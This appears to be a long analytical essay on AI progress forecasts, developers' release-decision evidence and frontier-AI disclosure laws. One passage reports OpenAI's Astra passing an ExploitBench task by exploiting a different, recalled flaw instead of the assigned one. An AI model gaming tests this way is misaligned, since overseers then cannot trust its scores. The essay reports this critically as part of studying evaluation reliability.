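The critics would have objected even if the code had been correct. titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical support, or to have passed tests against data, before anyone makes decisions with it. Many of the AI 2027 inputs meet neither condition. They are also irreproducible, in the sense that a second team can rerun the simulation with Lifland's numbers but can't obtain those numbers independently, as it could remeasure a model's score. Lifland and Jurkovic worked together from the same evidence, yet one estimated ten work years and the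 other six weeks.

*Comments on AI 2027* also objects to the second method in particular, arguing that people are bad at listing what a task requires, so they discover new gaps when AI closes the known ones. A reply in the same discussion accepts the warning, but says that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer that a perfect score would leave AI far from replacing programmers. Lifland tries to account for unknown gaps by allowing 5.5 months for them, but nobody can check that number until the known gaps have closed.

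The AI Futures Project answers that there isn't enough evidence to forecast advanced AI without judgement. People who refuse to use a model still have to decide what to study or where to work, and they end up relying on unstated guesses. The project argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It responds similarly to the charge that the model is too complicated for so little data. If the project left out a factor it considers important, it would have to adjust the final date by feel, and readers would see less of the reasoning.

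One of Lifland's estimates shows what publication makes possible. He put the gap for working without outside feedback at 6 months, with an interval of 0.8 to 45, and gave the steps:

1. Taking away the scores that AI agents receive while they work on RE-Bench would set them back by 1 to 18 months.
2. That is only 5 to 50 per cent of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, "so multiply by 2 to 10".
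3. Earlier milestones will already have covered 50 to 90 per cent of the distance, so only 10 to 50 per cent of it remains.

He reports that an AI model, o3-mini, combined these ranges for him. Repeating the calculation, with the ranges treated as independent 80 per cent intervals and lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, like the gaps in the simulation), gives 4.2 months, with an interval of 0.7 to 27, which doesn't match his result. But 5 per cent of the way implies a factor of 20, not 10, and using 20 gives exactly 6 months, with an interval of 0.8 to 45. The "10" is almost certainly a slip in the text, and the simulation used the right numbers.

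A reader can check the arithmetic of a judgement and replace any step she disagrees with, but she can't check whether 1 to 18 months was a sensible starting point. Publishing the reasons for an estimate opens it to criticism without making it reproducible, and a forecast should state which of its inputs rest on judgement in this way. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project added a disclaimer to the AI 2027 forecast, saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. According to the description of the project's new model, only some of the inputs rest on data.

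The exchange also supports publishing a forecast's inputs. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi observes that forecasters get criticism this thorough by posting a wrong answer at length. If the inputs had been hidden, the forecast would have looked more authoritative, but its errors would have remained.

### How the dates moved

Each major revision in 2025 gave a later date. The table shows the median for a superhuman coder with Lifland's inputs.

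| Version | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| May 2025 version with the multiplier corrected | November 2029 | Not given |

In the first method, the changes together cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30. The AI Futures Project calls this drop substantial but normal for a young field. It still considers 2027 plausible, though less likely than when it published the scenario.

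Most of the shift in May came from changing one equation, after comments by another outside critic, Peter Johnson. The April version assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for good, which ignores diminishing returns. In the new version, each equal step of progress required total research effort to double. Suppose a company has done eight years' worth of research. The next step takes eight more years' worth, which is four years at double speed. The step after that takes 16 years' worth, or eight years at double speed. This change alone delayed the median of the first method by 13 months.

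Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each of the seven May changes separately. The effects on the first method add up to 21 months, but the total shift was 18. One reason is chance, since each figure comes from only 5,000 runs and could be off by a month or two. Chance also slightly changed the results when the AI Futures Project reran the original simulation for its reply to titotal.

In December 2025 it replaced both methods with a single new model. Using the median of every input and no random draws, the new model gives a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method, run in the same way with the accelerating curve, gives January 2027. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference of five years roughly as follows:

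| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the growth of the horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the five-year shift comes from new measurements, which showed 80 per cent horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. The rest comes from changes in the forecasters' thinking, so most of the shift to a later date is not evidence that AI progress had slowed.

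The choice of curve still has a large effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, ran the new model with his own inputs and a constant rate of doubling instead of an accelerating one. This change delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With a shorter doubling time of about four months, which METR's recent data suggest, the constant curve gave 2030.

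New equations also reversed a conclusion about whether research speed doubles faster and faster after AI takes over AI research. In the old model's median case, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the doubling times added up to a finite total, as in the series above. In the new model, if AI improves only in its "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling in the median case takes 1.2 times as long as the last, and the total has no limit. Doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of the new model's runs.

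### A different event under a similar name

The new model's main milestone is the "Automated Coder" instead of the superhuman coder. An Automated Coder can replace a company's whole coding staff but, unlike a superhuman coder, doesn't have to be 30 times faster or run in 30 times as many copies, so it should arrive earlier. Comparing its date with the old date for a superhuman coder therefore understates how far the forecast has moved.

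The new definition also leaves some room for interpretation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could make that choice and still get more done with both, so coding could count as automated while many programmers still had useful work. The same update reports that the group's forecasts have become slightly earlier, and it uses evidence beyond METR's time horizons.

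A term can also change meaning within one model. In the AI 2027 forecast, the first method measured horizons against people like those METR had timed, and the second measured them against top experts, who work faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that the same AI system's horizon would be perhaps a fifth as long on the second scale. The write-up didn't explain this difference until December 2025.

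Readers have also confused different summaries of one forecast. When the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, its members considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians were later because the possible dates extend over decades. Lifland adjusted the simulations' results for factors they left out, such as politics and mistakes in the model, and arrived at a median of 2030. Zvi wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

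### An epidemic model that passed its check

Epidemiologists went through a similar dispute in 2020. Imperial College London had used a simulation called CovidSim to estimate how many people would die of Covid-19 under different policies, and its March report influenced the British lockdown. When the code became public, programmers attacked its quality and doubted that anyone could repeat the results. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, reran the simulation under CODECHECK, a scheme in which an outsider runs the code behind a scientific paper and certifies the output. His results closely matched the report's.

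A team led by Wouter Edeling then studied CovidSim's inputs, of which there are more than 900. The team varied the ones that seemed to matter and found that the predicted deaths depended heavily on just 19 of them, and that the simulation magnified the uncertainty in their values. Even though the code ran correctly, its predictions could be far off if those inputs were wrong. Epidemiologists could narrow some of them down within weeks by studying patients, but AI forecasters may have to wait years to learn what time horizon a superhuman coder needs.

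### What a checkable simulation has to publish

Lifland and Jurkovic published more than most forecasters do, including their code, the range for nearly every input, their reasons, and dated corrections. Their critics still had to work out some of the equations from the code and ask the authors what they had meant. To let an outsider check a simulation without such help, the forecasters would have to publish:

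- the definition of the event, and whether the headline date is the simulation's median, its most likely year or somebody's adjusted view;
- the code, with a version number for each published result, and the equations in the text, so that a reader can compare the two;
- every input with its range, the shape of its distribution and any correlation with other inputs, along with its origin: a measurement, a calculation or a named person's judgement;
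- the number of runs and the random seed, which lets an outsider get exactly the same figures, and the results from a few other seeds, which show how much the figures vary by chance;
- sensitivity tests that change the inputs one at a time and in combination, and that also swap the growth curve, since no range of inputs covers a wrong equation;
- a backcast, including the parts that fit badly;
- a dated record of revisions that divides each change in the forecast among new data, new judgements, new equations and corrected mistakes.

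## Forecasts and trend claims inside release decisions

Simulations like the one behind AI 2027 influence what people expect of AI in general. A release decision requires a narrower judgement, about one model over the months when people will be using it, but that judgement is still partly a forecast. Companies' documents show that they have relied on old test results for new models, defined a threshold as a rate of progress, and raised a model's danger rating before they had confirmed that it has the dangerous capability. The press also reports other trend figures around a release, but there is no sign that the company used them.

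### How long a result stays valid

A test result goes out of date because users find better prompts and tools for the same model and the developer builds better models. Anthropic tried to allow for better tools when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company asked staff to forecast whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

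For some newer models, Anthropic relies on a comparison with a model it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, saw no new worrying behaviour, and gave it the same "very low" rating for alignment risk. Such a comparison doesn't show that the older result still holds. If users have since found ways to draw more capability out of Fable 5, the assessments of both Fable 5 and Opus 5 are out of date.

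A developer could instead use a measured trend to schedule its next tests, but AISI's 80 per cent time horizons for hacking tasks show that such a schedule could be badly wrong. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government announced with AISI's first trends report. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

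Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. Within about eight months, Mythos Preview had a perfect record on AISI's six tasks of that length or longer. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, but a company that had scheduled its next tests using the first rate could have run them more than two years late.

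AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore didn't depend on any single past model, but AISI couldn't have learned from this check that the next two models would depart from the trend.

The horizons also depend on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Attackers can use more tokens, so the trend could be roughly right about the pace of progress and still understate what a model can do when it is released.

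AISI publishes the trend to help governments prepare, and warns that the fitted curve is not a prediction. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a security adviser who told business leaders that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. The adviser's comment was part of the public debate after an announcement, and isn't evidence that Anthropic used AISI's figure when it decided who could have the model.

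### A threshold for speed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of AI progress and the increase lasts. To test this, Anthropic has to measure whether its models are improving faster than before, and then decide how much of the change AI caused. If progress doubled because the company had bought more chips, the threshold would not be met.

For the measurement, Anthropic added a section on the "capability trajectory" to its system card for Mythos Preview. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and puts models and benchmarks on one scale. An outside summary of the card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that Anthropic has its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic plots the scores against time, chooses an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one straight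 line before it and another after it, and compares their slopes:

slope ratio = (points gained per year after the breakpoint) / (points gained per year before it)

A ratio above 1 means that progress sped up. The ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, according to a companion page, *Claude Mythos Preview*. In a passage of the card that andsoitis posted on a forum, Anthropic acknowledges that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method.

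Later figures from Anthropic help explain why the ratio is so unstable. A line through eight of its leading models, up to Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it five months ahead of the trend. Suppose a second line starts from a point on the first and ends at Mythos Preview. If it starts six months before Mythos Preview, it rises by 25.2 points a year, which is 1.9 times the first line's slope. The ratio is 2.7 if it starts three months before and 3.6 if it starts two months before, even though Mythos Preview is equally far above the first line in all three cases.

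The next model, Opus 4.7, gave little support to the idea of a lasting change. It scored about 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Its score didn't directly affect the ratio, because only models that advance the frontier count and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. That rule is reasonable for measuring a frontier, but a bend in the trend produced by one model can remain for months before there is another frontier model to check it against.

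The difficulty of most of the index's benchmarks was also below Mythos Preview's capability level, which made the model's score more uncertain.

### What caused the bend

Most of Anthropic's range for the ratio is above 2, so the conclusion that the model hadn't crossed the threshold depended heavily on what had caused the bend. Anthropic traced the bend to specific advances that its human researchers had made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time. It was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

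The public can't check the attribution. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's admission that its most direct evidence is also what "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advance are sensitive. External reviewers received more information. Zvi also points out that the test is backward-looking. Any help Mythos Preview itself gave researchers would show up only in later models, some months after the release decision.

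He reports a dispute over whether the trend bent. Ramez Naam put Mythos Preview on Epoch's public index and concluded that it broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, because Claude models had moved from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questions whether that analysis is meaningful. Even if Naam is right, his result wouldn't show whether Anthropic caught up through its own researchers' ideas or through heavy use of AI, because the index records the gain either way.

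In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff, and didn't cross the threshold. In November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based partly on models it expected to build. Including expected models is more cautious, because safeguards take time to prepare. But the forecast is harder to check than the slope ratio, because an outsider would need Anthropic's projections for future models and its estimate of how fast its researchers would have worked without AI.

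### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic based its case that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests. METR reviewed this case with access to some unpublished material and found several weaknesses.

The lowest available answer to the key question was that the model was unlikely (below 50 per cent) to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 per cent. Staff read in the survey's opening line that their answers were a main input for ruling ASL-4 (Anthropic's next level of safeguards) in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

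Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them for clarification and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure, because nobody asks the other 11 employees whether their answers were too low.

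METR also objected to the inference from the survey, because ruling out a complete replacement for researchers doesn't rule out dangerous acceleration. An AI system that did all the coding, experiments and analysis, while people chose the direction, would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use isn't available when a developer first decides whether to release a model. METR's official review began on 6 March, about a month after the release. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and it made no redactions.

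Anthropic used a survey again for Mythos Preview. One of 18 respondents thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

### Evidence that only the company has

Anthropic has a good reason for relying on internal evidence. Its *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks measure what AI systems can do but can't show how much they are speeding up AI development. One of its examples is CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models scored about 20 per cent in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. This shows that they can rerun other people's research, but not whether a company's own researchers now finish their projects sooner.

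Independent researchers Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice. They propose tracking, among other things, the capital share of research spending (the portion spent on equipment such as computers rather than on people) and whether AI speeds up new capabilities more than it speeds up safety work. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic report its spending on different research inputs and the efficiency of its algorithms over time. An auditor could check spending against a company's accounts, which is much easier than checking whether an employee's guess was sensible.

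In September 2026, Anthropic published a separate index in which Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work. This share doesn't convert easily into a speed. If that 26 per cent now took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the time research takes. The real multiplier could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to check what it does.

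A post on Redwood Research's blog makes a similar point about programming. Even if AI writes 90 per cent of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, according to the post, because AI makes it easy to write large amounts of code with little value. A reader questioned this because the measure under discussion counted only code that people had committed to the relevant projects.

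Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. If they apply "leading" too broadly, the index will be too high. A newer rating model could also change the index even if the work stayed the same. Having people outside the company rate a sample of the same tasks would help show how large the rating error is.

| Evidence | What an outsider can obtain | What she would still need |
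|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio | Epoch's public scores, and the range of ratios for Mythos Preview | Anthropic's internal scores, which aren't directly comparable with the public ones |
| Cause of the bend | Anthropic's statement that people made the advances | The details of the advances, and records of how much AI helped |
| Staff survey | The number of respondents, a summary, and METR's account of the questions | The individual answers and the follow-up conversations |
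| Work that Claude "leads" | The overall percentage | The work records and the rating model's instructions |

Outsiders can more easily check claims about what a model can do. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public index, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks to test Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a big step forward in hacking, and found a major advance in exploit development. No comparable set of public results exists for the speed of research inside one company.

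The obvious objection is that Anthropic defines the threshold, collects the data, decides which causes count and has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi thought Anthropic was right to release that model under its existing safeguards, but that its process "is breaking down" and wasn't on track to get later decisions right reliably. METR's review supports both judgements. Confidentiality can explain why Anthropic won't describe a research advance in public, but not why the lowest answer option in a survey covers everything below 50 per cent.

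OpenAI tests for the same danger by giving the model tasks. It evaluated GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 per cent, below the indicative threshold for "High" in AI self-improvement. These bugs are private too, but an auditor with access could rerun the test, though they would still have to decide whether fixing bugs is a good guide to the speed of research.

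### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI has used a trend as a reason for caution. After its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it expected its next models' cybersecurity capabilities to continue on the same trajectory, so it began planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High" in that area. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

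OpenAI's first statement about Astra, on 7 August, was a different kind of precaution because it was based on uncertainty about what an existing model could do rather than on a projection. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days. It told readers which threshold was at stake and what it was doing in response, but published no scores, so they couldn't tell how close the evidence came to meeting the threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary and said that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

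When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it published benchmark results and short accounts of the browser and operating-system attacks. It described the test conditions in the system card two days later. Experts supervised the attacks for safety but weren't allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra had web access, the source code of its targets and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the job). It broke into the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

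The card also gave a reason to distrust the perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its own code on the target.

In Irregular's tests on FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and both routes to Critical in OpenAI's definition require hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts did report success against a hardened browser and operating system. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's team may have given Astra more time and more subagents. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI is withholding the product names and detailed configurations while the flaws may remain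 unpatched.

The uncertainty would matter more if OpenAI later argued that another model was below Critical because it couldn't beat "fully hardened" targets. Readers would then need to know exactly what those targets were.

OpenAI also rated Astra "High" in biology as a precaution, after Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on the model's ability, which raised the score to 90 per cent. Astra would still have exceeded the threshold, with about 86 per cent, if it had done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. OpenAI says further laboratory studies with human volunteers may still change the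 rating.

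## What disclosure rules require and what they lack

OpenAI's system card for Astra gives test scores and indicative thresholds, and explains how OpenAI counted refusals. American law required very little of this. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, California was the only US state with a frontier-model law in force, and that law requires developers only to summarize their risk assessments and the results. The European Union requires developers to disclose more, but mostly to a regulator.

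A developer may have to publish a summary, keep records, give a regulator access to its records or its model, or submit to an audit. A summary is never enough for a rerun. Records are enough to reproduce a score if the law lets someone outside the company read them. Replication also requires access to the model.

| Rules | Publish | Keep | Give a regulator | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | A summary, where the risk makes one necessary | A detailed description of the tests and results | A model report before release; more documents and the model itself on request | None, but outside evaluators must test the model, with two exemptions |
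| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | Anything redacted from a published document, for five years | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California; a state office may add reporting duties | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027; audits from January 2028) | As in California, in machine-readable form | As in California, plus the full audit reports | As in California, plus redacted audit reports | Every year, on compliance |

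### Europe's definition of reproducibility

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. (The threshold in the American laws is 10²⁶.) Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, run and document adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks.

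The safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice details a way for companies to meet their duties under Article 55, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. Companies may also show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) promise valid and reproducible evaluations. The chapter defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from the same input data, computing methods, code and test conditions, so that other people can check or improve on them. This covers both reproducing results from saved records and running the same model again on the same tasks. It does not cover replication with new tasks, so a test with unrepresentative questions could meet the definition and fail only the separate requirement of validity.

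The code doesn't give the public a right to try the rerun. A signatory sends its evidence to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, in a model report due before the model goes on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The company must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification. These details were missing from the public reports that Reed and colleagues scored.

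The model report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can expose a common fault. In the institutes' Intercode tests, about 17 per cent of Model F's attempts failed and showed signs that the task was broken. Five random transcripts would have had a 62 per cent chance of including at least one of those attempts. For a fault that affects 2 per cent of attempts, the chance is 10 per cent.

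Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years, a duty that the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025) leaves to the safety chapter. The description might omit the transcripts, but the AI Office can also ask for access to the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and model access, and to order recalls. Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU has rules that expressly give a public authority the information and model access needed for a replication. To replicate a biological test, the AI Office would also need specialist staff and a secure place to work.

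The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions. A company can skip this outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption relies partly on benchmark comparisons, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5.

### California's summaries

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model above the computing threshold and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess capability thresholds. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments,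 the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework.

The Act doesn't define "summary" or require developers to publish a score, the number of questions, the elicitation method or the model version tested. A developer could arguably comply by writing that it had assessed the model under its framework, found it below the biological threshold and consulted one outside evaluator. Such a report would earn few points under STREAM, the reporting checklist for biological tests.

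The record-keeping duty is narrow too. If a developer redacts something from a published document, it must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. This rule doesn't cover test transcripts that never appeared in any document, so a developer could delete them after a release without breaking it.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If a developer wrongly declares a model safe because its testers wrote weak prompts, the state's attorney general would need the test records to show that the statement was unreasonable, and the developer may no longer have them.

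SB 53 follows an approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called for policy based on "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how to put this into practice in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They explain that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims.

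The second half of that description is an overstatement. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but the Act gives it no express right to see the results of individual tests or to use a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the Act's accountability provisions "vague", partly because they include no independent audit.

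Singer and colleagues also think that SB 53 is only a first step and that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and verification. They say the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks should be. That decision could affect whether tests can be rerun. If California expected a framework to specify how a company will elicit a model's abilities and keep its test records, the company would have to follow those specifications, because a developer can be fined for not following its own framework.

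California Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two more bills on outside checks of AI models, CIO Dive reports. One sets out how verification organisations can assess models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an outside checker.

### The replication clause New York dropped

New York came closer to requiring evidence that an outsider could use. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature first considered in 2025 would have required large developers to record their specific tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They would also have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use plus five years, and hire an independent auditor every year. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a nearly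 identical record-keeping clause.

Even this clause would not have guaranteed that anyone could rerun an evaluation. It required records only "as and when reasonably possible", and it covered the procedure but did not give anyone access to the model. The bill also gave few people a right to read the records. The auditor could see unredacted material as needed, and the attorney general could demand the full safety protocol and audit report, but the "third parties" whose needs determined the level of detail had no right to receive anything.

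Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise took much of California's text and kept some of the original bill's provisions. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

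The amendment by the New York State Legislature (2026) repealed and replaced the earlier article. The new text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains neither the replication clause nor an audit requirement. New York therefore does not require replicable test records, although summaries of the original bill still circulate.

Hochul had a point about specificity, because a developer could not have known how much detail was "sufficient". But the legislature could have fixed this by listing the records that a second team needs. Part of the clause could still return through an office that the new text creates in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Requiring developers to send test records to the office would fit this power better than requiring them only to keep the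 records.

### Illinois's audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, large developers must each hire an auditor every year with proven competence in frontier-model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

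Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber sent to the other, the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, and must report on material deviations, internal controls and the audit method. The auditor has no duty to rerun tests and no express right to use the model.

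A developer could therefore pass an audit with a badly chosen threshold, as long as it applied the threshold as its framework promised. It could also fail with a safe model, for example by skipping a promised review. An auditor has much less to check in a general promise to test carefully than in precise commitments about testing, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

The developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor could still reproduce results by running the grading code on the developer's computers, but these conditions would make it hard to ask a second specialist about a suspicious result.

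Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. Readers will learn how the auditor worked and what kinds of information the auditor saw, but may not learn which test failed.

Summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could therefore collect every developer's summaries automatically and notice a missing item or a changed threshold, but she couldn't verify a score, because the summaries leave out the attempts the score is based on.

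The transparency reports start in 2027, but they summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028, though large developers that operate in California already have such a framework.

### Auditing the claim itself

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more demanding kind of audit, in which auditors would use secure access to unpublished information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They define four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

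This approach would directly cover the statement "our model is below the biological threshold," whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its procedure for reaching that statement. The difference matters most when a company faithfully follows a poor procedure.

Cost is a common objection to such duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics thought even that law's lighter requirements could burden developers and inhibit innovation. For companies with revenue above $500 million, the direct cost of checking looks manageable. Marking saved answers again costs very little. A new laboratory trial with 700 volunteers would cost roughly $2 million in wages, or 0.4 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue. The cost would matter more to small developers, which the American laws exempt from most of these duties.

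Delay is a more serious drawback. Anthropic announced at least five new models between February and November 2026, so an annual audit will come after most of the release decisions it examines. An audit before every release would be more useful, but it would either delay the release or give the auditor only a few days, which is often all outside evaluators get now. Auditors could reduce this problem by examining the testing system, including its harness, grading code and records, once a year and then checking only what has changed before each release.

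Protecting trade secrets justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but it is a weak reason to withhold it from everyone. Illinois's on-site rules protect secrets and still require an outsider to read unredacted documents. The limits become a problem when a company also decides which records count as necessary. An auditor who sees only the runs the company selected can confirm the arithmetic but miss a worse result from another run.

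The shortage of auditors is harder to solve, because the people who understand these tests often work for the companies, their evaluators or the government. As a small example, one of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Singer and colleagues disclose these moves. Morrison Foerster advises developers to start looking for auditors before 2028.

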